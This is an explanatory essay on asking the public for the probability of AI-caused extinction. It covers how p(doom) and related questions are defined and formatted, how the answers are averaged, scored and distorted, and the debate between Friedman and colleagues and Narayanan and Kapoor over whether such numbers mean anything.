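# Asking the public how likely AI catastrophe is: what the answers mean and what the asking does

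## What a probability question asks, and how its answers are read

Polling firms, researchers and campaigners ask members of the public how likely it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale. Many ask for a percentage. Some ask once, using a sample chosen to represent a whole country. Others ask the same audience before and after a talk or a short conversation and measure how much the answers change. Interpreting either kind of result requires a few ideas from probability, survey design and forecasting.

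A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 100% that represents how strongly a person expects an event, given what they know. Two people can therefore give different figures for the same event without either making an arithmetic error. Researchers call getting people to state such a number "elicitation." A frequency, such as the share of April days with rain, comes from counting past events. There are no past human extinctions to count, so any figure for extinction by AI is subjective, including an expert's.

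In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) treated a subjective probability as enough for a risk to exist. His example was the first atomic bomb test, which some people worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but by Bostrom's definition the risk existed at the time because the people who had to decide could not rule it out with what they knew.

### Which event

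Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would end intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He distinguished such risks from horrible disasters that humanity could eventually recover from, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons.

The definition covers two outcomes, and survey questions often include both. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means roughly that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Respondents had to decide for themselves how much loss of control counts. The chance of "extinction or disempowerment" is at least as high as the chance of extinction alone,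 so a newspaper that reports the answer as the chance of extinction may overstate it. The size of the overstatement is unknown because respondents gave one number for both outcomes.

"Catastrophe" has an even looser meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions about large risks, ran a tournament that defined a catastrophe as any event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years, or over 800 million people at today's population. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets a far lower threshold for a "major harm event" in its 2026 survey, at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A person could consistently give a 70% chance to a major harm event and a 0.1% chance to extinction.

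Then there is p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People who use it do not agree on what counts as doom. The essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, but only for misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) killing or disempowering everyone. Its figure for people using AI to bring about extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways is about 8%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has published a longer set of figures, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces:

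- 11% that most humans die because of an AI takeover
- 20% that most humans die, from any cause, within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete
- 22% that AI takes over, whether or not most people die
- 46% that humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within those ten years.

Christiano could give any of the four probabilities as his p(doom), and none of them is strictly the chance of extinction, because "most humans" does not mean all humans.

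Questions can also include conditions that are easily left out when the answers are reported. A question may set a date, or name a route such as loss of control over AI systems. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) told the audience at a Harvard book talk to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so each answer is a conditional probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will step in, and puts the risk at 40% if they don't and 4% if they do. That person's correct answer to the Harvard question is 40%, but their overall probability is 22% (half of 40% plus half of 4%).

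### One question, five response formats

The response format is the form the answer must take. The table shows how a respondent who thinks the chance is 1 in 200 (0.5%) could answer the question "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction before 2100?" in five formats.

| Response format | What the respondent sees | Answer from a person who thinks 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Open percentage | "There is a ___ percent chance" | 0.5, or 0 or 1 after rounding |
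| Slider | A line from 0 to 100 that moves in whole numbers | 0 or 1 |
| Ranges | Seven boxes, from "under 5%" to "above 95%" | Under 5% |
| Verbal scale | Five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" | Very unlikely |
| 1-in-X | "There is a 1-in-___ chance" | 200 |

An open-ended probability question lets people type any percentage, but they tend to type whole numbers. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 survey of 395 people in the United States, used this format to ask about the chance of human extinction from any cause. The paper suggests that many of those who typed 0 had rounded down.

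The seven boxes in the table are those of Kestin and Soares. To calculate averages, they replaced each box with its midpoint, so "under 5%" became 2.5%. The respondent at 1 in 200 is therefore counted at five times the real figure, and anyone at one in a million is counted at 25,000 times theirs. The boxes also distort changes in people's answers. A move from 19% to 21% crosses a boundary and counts as 17.5 points, because the midpoint rises from 12.5% to 30%, while a move from 21% to 39% stays in the same box and counts as no change.

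Verbal scales spare people from working with numbers, but the words don't stand for fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues equated "unlikely" with 10–40% in one of their questions, while Kestin and Soares printed it beside 5–20%.

The 1-in-X format is the only one of the five that gives very small chances as much room as large ones. Dividing 100 by X converts an answer to a percentage. But a larger X means a smaller chance, and according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers who compare 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second is the bigger risk because 700 is the bigger number. Researchers sometimes print the odds of familiar events next to the question, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. These examples help people place their answers on an unfamiliar scale, but they may also cause anchoring, in which people's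 answers shift toward a number they have already seen.

### Ten answers, three headlines

Suppose ten people answer in open percentages, and their answers (invented here) are 0, 1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 15, 50, 50 and 90.

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, or 223/10 = 22.3%. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order of size. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which are 5% and 10%, so the median is 7.5%. The mode is the most common answer, 1%. An editor could honestly report these results as "Public puts risk of AI extinction at 22%", "Typical person sees a 7.5% risk of AI extinction", "Most common answer on AI extinction: 1%" or "Three in ten see at least an even chance".

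The mean is highest because a few large answers dominate it. The three people who answered 50%, 50% and 90% account for 190 of the 223 points. Very small answers barely affect the mean. If the three people who said 1% had said one in a million, the mean would fall only from 22.3% to 22.0%, and the median would not change. The mode, which is the answer those three share, would drop ten-thousandfold.

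Real answers about extinction are lopsided in the same way. On the main question that Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A poll figure is hard to interpret if it isn't labeled as a mean or a median, and comparing one poll's mean with another's median is an error.

### Reliability, coherence and accuracy

An answer is reliable if the same person gives it again when asked later without new information. Testing this requires asking the same people twice. A median that stays the same from one year's poll to the next is weaker evidence, because individual changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out, or the two polls may have reached different people.

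Coherence means that a person's answers do not contradict each other. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey of AI researchers, relies in its *FAQ* on the rule that the chance of extinction at any time cannot be lower than the chance within a hundred years. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that people commonly put a lower probability on a war in the next three years than on a war in each individual year. Karger and his colleagues consider checks for coherence especially valuable where nobody can check accuracy.

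Groups can also look incoherent. Grace and colleagues got a higher median probability for extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI than for the same outcome caused by AI advances of any kind, although the second event includes the first. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the medians cannot both be right if they are read as one group's estimates.

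Accuracy concerns the match between answers and the world. A person who insists on 0% for every extinction question is perfectly reliable and perfectly coherent, and may be badly wrong. One part of accuracy is calibration: of all the events to which a person gives 70%, about 70% should happen. Forecasting researchers commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score:

(p − o)²

The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and researchers average the score over many questions. Some, including Karger and colleagues, double it. For a person whose real belief is q, the expected score from stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating makes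 the expected score worse.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities, so it is poorly suited to rare events. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million scores almost 0, even though the first probability is ten thousand times the second. For existential risks, Karger and colleagues therefore prefer a logarithmic rule, under which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it occurs.

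Neither rule can properly score a forecast of extinction, because both need an outcome, o. For a forecast about 2100, o is unknown until then, and if extinction comes first, nobody will be left to calculate the score. Anyone who can calculate it must therefore enter 0 for o, which always gives the lowest forecast the best score, however large the danger was. People might survive permanent disempowerment and be able to score forecasts of it, but they would have to agree that it was permanent.

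Researchers use substitutes for scoring forecasts of extinction directly. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk*, a report on the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, scores forecasts on 38 short-run questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The forecasters included superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments on short-run questions. Karger and colleagues proposed another substitute, in which teams of accurate forecasters predict the median answer of another such team and learn within days how close they came. Good results on either test are a reason to take a forecaster's view of extinction more seriously, but they don't measure the accuracy of that view.

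### Asking before and after

A pre/post survey asks the same people the same questions before and after an event. Kestin and Soares did this at the Harvard talk and matched each person's two sets of answers. Some people leave early or skip the second form, so without matching, a change in the average could come from a change in who replied. A matched survey shows how much these people's answers changed and in which direction.

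A change between people's first and second answers cannot show that the arguments persuaded them. The first question may have set them thinking, and they might have revised their answers after an hour alone without hearing any arguments. Psychologists call this a question-behaviour effect: being asked about something changes what people later do or think. Respondents may also sense what the questioner hopes to hear and say it, which is known as a demand effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience may have felt this pressure, and that anonymous polling reduces but does not remove it. Some answers may also change at random. These changes mostly cancel out in a large group, but people who start at 0% can only move up.

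A control group deals with several of these problems at once. The researcher randomly assigns people to hear either the talk or something unrelated, and asks both groups the same questions at the same two times. Suppose the average answer rises from 20% to 30% among those who hear the talk, and from 20% to 26% in the control group. The talk accounts for about 4 of the 10 points, and the other 6 would have occurred without it, because of second thoughts, the day's news or the act of asking. To isolate the effect of asking, the researcher needs another group that is asked only at the end.

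Demand effects can still occur with this design, because only one of the groups has heard a speaker argue for a high number. Random assignment also does not make an audience typical. People who choose to attend a talk on extinction may respond to it differently from people who stay at home.

One view is that pollsters should ask the public for a number anyway, because a percentage is definite enough to compare and argue about. Another is that nobody should trust laypeople's numbers as estimates, because they depend so much on the question's wording and format and no outcome will ever correct them. A third is that pollsters would learn more by asking something else, such as how worried people are or which policies they would support.

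## The case for asking the public for a number

People who favour asking for a percentage argue that anyone who takes a position on a danger already relies on some idea of how likely it is. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) make this argument about foreign policy in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They say nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing it is likely enough to succeed for the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks, so the only choice is how to assess that probability "in the most meaningful way possible". The same reasoning applies to voters whether or not they want governments to slow AI development.

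The evidence for this view comes from intelligence analysis, household surveys and forecasting tournaments. Almost none of it concerns AI.

### Words can hide a disagreement

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board the same question. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, so they had agreed on the sentence without agreeing on what it meant.

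Kent responded with a table that tied phrases to ranges of probability. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take about 10. He had started with eleven levels of likelihood but cut them to five because the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", resisted even five. Kent conceded their best point, that many readers would miss the distinctions however carefully the writer drew them. Wark's companion survey, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other phrases.

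Kent also noticed that his table would label a serious danger with a 30% chance "improbable", a word he thought would reassure readers far more than the writer intended.

Experiments outside intelligence work have found similar confusion. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes research in which people translated phrases into numbers. The middle half of their answers for "possible" could span 43 percentage points. The meaning of a phrase also depends on the event. To most people, "a good chance" of being assaulted sounds higher than "a good chance" of rain tomorrow. The same respondent may therefore have different numbers in mind for "a good chance" of extinction and "a good chance" of rain.

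Publishing definitions helps only partly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines terms such as "very likely" as ranges of probability. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how laypeople in 24 countries interpret sentences containing these terms. Readers generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, though less so when the numerical range appeared beside the word. If readers treat statements about AI the same way, they will take "very unlikely" to mean a higher chance of extinction than the writer intended.

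### Survey economists and the percent chance

Even if words are vague, the public may not do better with numbers. The economist Charles Manski spent much of the 1990s testing whether people could. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), he writes that economists distrusted what people said and preferred to infer their beliefs from what they did. He objected that different combinations of beliefs and preferences can lead to the same choice.

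He illustrated this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half. They could be doing so because they value fairness, or because they are selfish but expect the other player to reject a low offer. An observer who sees only the offer cannot tell which. Opinions about AI policy are ambiguous in the same way. One person may oppose limits on AI because they think extinction is nearly impossible, and another because they think it is fairly likely but that limits would not prevent it. In a poll only about limits, their answers will look the same.

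Manski objects that verbal scales are vague and coarse. The General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, asked workers whether they were "very likely", "fairly likely", "not too likely" or "not at all likely" to lose their jobs. Workers may read these options differently, and four options let them express only a few degrees of uncertainty. A percentage has the same mathematical meaning for everyone, and a researcher can check whether a person's percentages contradict each other.

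When interviewers asked for the percent chance of simple yes-or-no events, at least 95% of respondents typically answered. Respondents used the whole scale, usually rounding to the nearest 5 but often giving single percentages near 0 and 100. Sceptics had told Manski that people would refuse to give percentages, or would say only 0, 50 or 100. The interviewers explained the scale first and began by asking about the chance of rain tomorrow. More complicated questions were less successful. Only 65% of those asked a series of questions about the size of their future Social Security payments, the US state pension, gave a complete set of usable answers.

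Manski also found that people who chose the same words could give very different percentages. In a pilot study before the 2000 US presidential election, he asked 50 people in Evanston, Illinois, how likely they were to vote, first as a percentage and then in words. Ten said they would "probably" vote. Six of the ten had given a 100% chance, and one had given 40%. The sample was tiny, but earlier research by the economist Thomas Juster had found that people's stated probabilities of buying a car or household appliance predicted their purchases better than yes-or-no answers about their intention to buy.

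There is some evidence of reliability as well. The Michigan Survey of Consumers asked people for the chance that a $1,000 investment in a diversified stock fund would be worth more a year later, and interviewed many of them again after six months. Manski reports this relationship between the two answers:

second answer = 24.14 + 0.43 × first answer

Someone who first said 20% would be expected to say about 33% six months later, and someone who first said 80%, about 59%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to about 26. The answers were therefore partly stable, but much of the difference between people did not last. Some of the change may have been reasonable, since the news and the year the question asked about had both changed.

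Manski's review includes another Social Security question, the closest it has to one about the distant future. Interviewers asked people how likely they were to be eligible for any benefits at age 70, and 2,384 of 2,457 gave a valid probability. The median was 40% among 30-year-olds, who were forty years from that age, and 100% among 65-year-olds. Younger people had more reason to be unsure because the system had longer to change before they retired.

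Still, that question was about respondents' own pensions. Manski concluded that answers are mostly, though not always, sensible and consistent when the questions concern "well-defined events that are relevant to respondents' lives". Human extinction would affect respondents' lives, but they have no experience of anything like it, and few will have thought about its probability before being asked. Manski also considered that people's beliefs may be too vague for a single number, and suggested letting them give a range, such as 1% to 20%. He later described research that raises doubts about whether people hold well-defined probabilities and report them accurately.

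### What rounding costs

People might be willing to give percentages and still add nothing by doing so. Someone who says 63% rather than "likely" may be making up the extra detail. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from the US intelligence community. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers and covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The test had three steps:

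1. Calculate the Brier scores of the original percentages.
2. Divide the scale from 0 to 100% into a few categories, and replace each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With three equal categories, every forecast from 67% to 100% becomes 83.3%.
3. Calculate the Brier scores again, and record the percentage change on each question. If the average score on a question rises from 0.160 to 0.200, rounding has made it 25% worse.

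Rounding can improve or worsen a forecast's score. If a 95% forecast is rounded to 83.3%, its Brier score worsens from 0.0025 to 0.028 when the event happens and improves from 0.90 to 0.69 when it doesn't. Rounding therefore helps overconfident forecasters and hurts those whose 95% forecasts come true 95% of the time. If rounding worsens scores across many questions, the original numbers must have contained real information.

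The researchers chose scales to match how intelligence analysts write. The two-category scale represents verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. The three-category scale represents low, moderate and high confidence. The seven-category scales represent lists of phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain". One version has equal categories, and the official US version from 2015 has narrower categories at the two ends. The table gives the average increase in Brier scores.

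| Forecasters | Seven categories (official) | Seven categories (equal) | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look large partly because their original scores were so close to zero that even a small increase is a large percentage. Their median loss with seven equal categories was 10.2%, a quarter of their average loss. Still, the best forecasters lost the most when they had to use broad categories.

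The top row is the most relevant to a public poll, and it gives only modest support for open percentages. Untrained people working alone lost 15% of their accuracy, by this measure, when the researchers reduced their answers to two categories, and almost none when they reduced them to seven. Friedman and his colleagues also estimated how many categories each person could use before more detail stopped detectably improving their score. The average superforecaster could use 11.3. The simplest statistical model in the article implies about 3.6 for an otherwise average man who was not a superforecaster. That figure may be too low, because small gains are hard to detect in people who answered few questions.

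Friedman and colleagues found that, after accounting for overall accuracy, education and skill with numbers did not predict who gained from using finer categories. An hour of training in probability did predict it. This is encouraging for less mathematical respondents, though most participants had degrees, so the study provides little evidence about people who struggle with percentages.

The test also ignores the risk that readers will misunderstand words. It assigns every phrase its correct midpoint, as if the reader knew exactly which range the forecaster meant, but Kent's official at the State Department didn't know. Seven boxes labelled with numbers would avoid that misunderstanding and, for untrained forecasters, lose very little accuracy.

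### Something to argue about

Two people may both say that extinction from AI is "unlikely." If one means 2% and the other 20%, they disagree by a factor of ten and don't know it. Once they state their numbers, they can ask each other for reasons. They may learn that one doubts AI will ever be powerful enough to kill everyone, while the other was counting disasters that leave survivors.

*The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier draft of the rounding study, describes a real conversation of this sort. In spring 2011, the CIA told President Obama that there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama pressed for something more definite. The agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%, and another CIA official said 95%. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that many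 counterterrorism officials had grown confident in their ability to find targets, while he was thinking of the agency's mistaken estimates about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and was wary of circumstantial evidence. The numbers had exposed a disagreement about how far to trust such evidence.

Obama was not entirely persuaded that the percentages helped. He questioned whether they "disguised uncertainty" instead of providing useful information.

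People who talk to the public about AI use numbers in a similar way. Interviews and conversations about AI risk now often open with "What's your p(doom)?" At the Harvard book talk, Kestin and Soares used a written form, so they got answers from the whole audience but could not ask any one person for reasons.

Street epistemology, a style of interviewing that grew out of conversations about religious belief, puts more weight on the reasons. The interviewer, often speaking to a stranger in a public place, asks the person to choose a claim and rate their confidence in it, commonly from 0 to 100. The interviewer then asks how they arrived at that rating and whether their method is reliable for finding the truth, and may ask for the rating again at the end. The number gives both people a starting point and shows small changes of mind that "I still mostly believe it" would hide. Whether asking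 for a number also changes the person's views is a separate question.

A confidence scale can cause confusion in questions about extinction, because confidence and probability are different things. Friedman and his colleagues give the example of a fair coin. Most people would put the chance of heads at 50% and be very confident in that figure. A person who answers "30 out of 100" on AI extinction could mean that it has a 30% chance of happening, or that they lean towards believing it will happen but have little to base this on. An interviewer can clear this up by first asking for the probability and then asking how sure the person is of it.

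### The objection about false precision

Critics say numerical estimates make guesses look like measurements. In 2007, the US National Intelligence Council said it expressed likelihood in words because numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern in survey experiments with national security professionals. Contrary to critics' fears, professionals who received numerical estimates became less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. Respondents in an ordinary poll also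 make their own estimates, and they do so without the training that the paper suggests might correct the problem.

The rounding study answers Lowenthal's question for the people who took part in it. They were volunteers who each made at least 25 forecasts in a year, on questions that closed an average of 76 days later. Friedman and his colleagues say that their data cannot show how precision affects accuracy over several years, and a question about extinction by 2100 covers a much longer period. The finding that untrained people's estimates carry more information than "likely" or "unlikely" probably extends to many subjects they know something about. But it gives no reason to think that a layperson who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3% knows something that a layperson who says 5% does not.

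The rounding study is weakest at the low end of the scale, where many answers about extinction fall. Among forecasters who were not superforecasters, rounding every forecast between 0 and 14% to the middle of that range worsened Brier scores by 3.4% on average but improved them slightly at the median. Under the logarithmic rule, which Karger and colleagues prefer for existential risks, rounding improved scores both on average and at the median. Many of these forecasters had evidently been too sure that unlikely things would not happen. When the researchers applied the logarithmic rule, they treated every forecast of 0 as 1% to avoid infinite penalties, so that part of the study cannot show whether people can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, a distinction that matters a great deal for extinction.

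Kent disliked vague language, but he thought some important questions had too little evidence for any estimate. He wanted analysts to call such events "possible", with no adjective or odds. Used sparingly, the word would alert readers to prepare for something whose likelihood nobody could judge. Some critics place human extinction from AI in this category. A pollster can allow for their view by offering "possible, but I can't give a number" as an alternative to a percentage, and reporting how many people choose it.

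## The case against treating laypeople's numbers as estimates

A poll that reports a 15% chance of extinction from AI can mislead readers in two ways. They may learn nothing about the danger from the figure, because nobody has good enough evidence to estimate it. They may also get a false picture of what respondents believe, because many of them had no figure in mind when the pollster asked. Either problem can occur without the other. Astronomers have good grounds for estimating the chance of a large asteroid impact, but most people would be guessing if a pollster asked them about it. Someone might also sincerely believe that the chance of extinction from AI is 15% and have no grounds for it.

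### No past cases, no theory, no track record

The objection about evidence comes mainly from critics of expert forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton University, start *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* with an invented forecast of an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would act on it without asking for evidence, because a probability can be a pure guess. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, reasoning from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

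Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group called a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate. When forecasters considered whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever left it, but they could compare the case with failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans, or whether humans would lose control of it.

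A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it would need about as much as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than those about asteroids, and it doesn't help predict whether people could control such a system.

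That leaves judgement, and expert judgements vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures too close to zero to make out on the tournament's graph. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor read their written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation that ordinary people engage in when they talk about superintelligent AI. If they are right, experts' estimates are no better than the public's, but only because neither group has much to base an estimate on.

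A good record can be a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain an estimate, but a good record on elections would not make someone believable on alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor see extinction from AI as equally unlike anything forecasters have practised on. They add that a record is weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always states it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and by little. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing the first forecaster to be better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion using Brier scores.

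Their conclusion that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration from a track record goes too far. Comparing total scores is inefficient, but a researcher could instead collect all the events to which a forecaster gave 1%. If there were 300 unrelated events and none happened, the forecaster's 1% was probably too high, because 300 events that each had a real 1% chance would all fail to happen only about 5% of the time. This test could reveal that someone exaggerates the chances of ordinary rare events, but it would not show that their errors on those events carry over to AI.

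Averaging the guesses of thousands of people can still produce a poor estimate, because it cancels errors that point in different directions but not errors that everyone shares. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers share an upward error, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into the field. They also think that claiming a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety. A representative sample of the public avoids this selection problem, but the people in it may still share errors picked up from the same films and headlines.

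### The argument in September 2026

In a post that drew wide attention in early September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that most non-technical people would take the figure for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Some people who take the danger seriously also doubt such numbers. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

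Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay that month in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they write that estimates of the risk are no more rigorous than they were in 2024. They also clarify that they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and that they think numerical forecasts are generally a good thing. Narayanan advises a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute that collects experts' predictions about AI. They don't expect AI safety advocates to stop using probabilities, but they want people who hear those probabilities, especially policymakers, to know that no validated method produced them.

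Harford describes a current attempt to supply some of the missing evidence. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of 10% of the world's population. The smaller disasters may well happen, so researchers can check those forecasts and perhaps learn something about the larger risks. Astronomers similarly extrapolate from small asteroids, but they can use physics to connect small impacts with large ones, and nobody has a theory that connects a billion-pound loss with extinction.

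### The judgement behind a policy

Some forecasters reject the conclusion that governments should ignore these numbers. Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to the original essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that putting probabilities on such events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. Friedman and colleagues' point about foreign policy supports her, since a government relies on some judgement of how likely the danger is whether it restricts AI development or declines to.

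Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how a government could set the standard of proof without a probability of extinction. They want stronger justification for measures that target harms that have not yet occurred, restrict people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking.

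This makes the judgement less visible, but it is still there. How strong a justification should be depends partly on how likely the harm is. Few people would insist on normal lawmaking if they thought extinction was as likely as not, or accept emergency powers against a one-in-a-billion risk. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restricting AI development was likely to increase existential risk, which is a claim about which of two probabilities is larger. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could be confident of it when forecasts were so unreliable. They even use a number to explain their own position. After Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor said this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their own cutoff near 0.015%.

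A person can act on a risk without estimating its total size. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety because he did not know how worried he should be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The calculation doesn't require an estimate of the total risk, but it does require one of how much the work would reduce that risk, and the 0.1% is only a supposition.

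This dispute is about what a decision logically requires, so no experiment could settle it. Even if governments need a judgement about the danger, that is little reason to think the average answer of a thousand poll respondents is a good one.

### When "50" means "no idea"

Even if people have poor reasons for their poll answers, the answers might still be a useful record of what they believe. The other objection is to this claim, and it comes from research on surveys rather than on AI.

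When researchers ask people to supply their own percentage, the answers often cluster at 50. Some people are rounding, and some do think the event is as likely as not. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, proposed that others may be thinking of the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which can mean "it could go either way, and I don't know which", and so say "50" without intending a probability. They found that fewer people answered 50 when shown an explicit scale from 0 to 100% than when they had to produce a number themselves. People who sincerely believe an event has a 50% chance should give that answer whether or not they are shown a scale.

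Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) found in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* that children, less educated adults and people with weaker number skills answered 50 more often, as did people asked about events they felt little control over. People gave that answer less often when researchers asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm, instead of asking about one individual. Ordinary people have very little control over whether AI causes human extinction, and there is only one humanity, so a pollster can't easily rephrase the question as a share of a population. Pollsters who ask for open percentages should therefore expect many answers of 50 that aren't estimates, although these studies did not ask about AI.

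Because a spike at 50 doesn't show what any individual meant, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring Risk Perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for the chance that they would live or die in the next ten years, then asked whether their answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. People who answered 50 were more likely than those who gave other numbers to say they didn't know. These "don't know" responses also accounted statistically for the greater use of 50 among people with less education and weaker number skills. Answers that people labelled "don't know" were less valid by the researchers' tests than those they called good estimates.

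Empty fifties can do a lot of damage to an average when most real estimates are low. Suppose 20% of a sample answer 50 to mean "no idea", and the other 80% give real estimates that average 5%. The mean is:

0.20 × 50 + 0.80 × 5 = 10 + 4 = 14%

People with no estimate contribute 10 of the mean's 14 percentage points, making it almost three times the average among people who have one. The median is less affected. If at least two-thirds of the real estimates are below 10%, then more than half of all answers are too, so the median is also below 10%.

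The same problem can make opinions appear to change when they haven't. Suppose this sample attends a talk, and half of those who had no idea come away with estimates that average 5%, like everyone else's. The mean falls to 0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × 5 = 9.5%. A newspaper could report that the talk had cut the audience's estimate of the danger by a third, even though nobody who already had an estimate had changed it.

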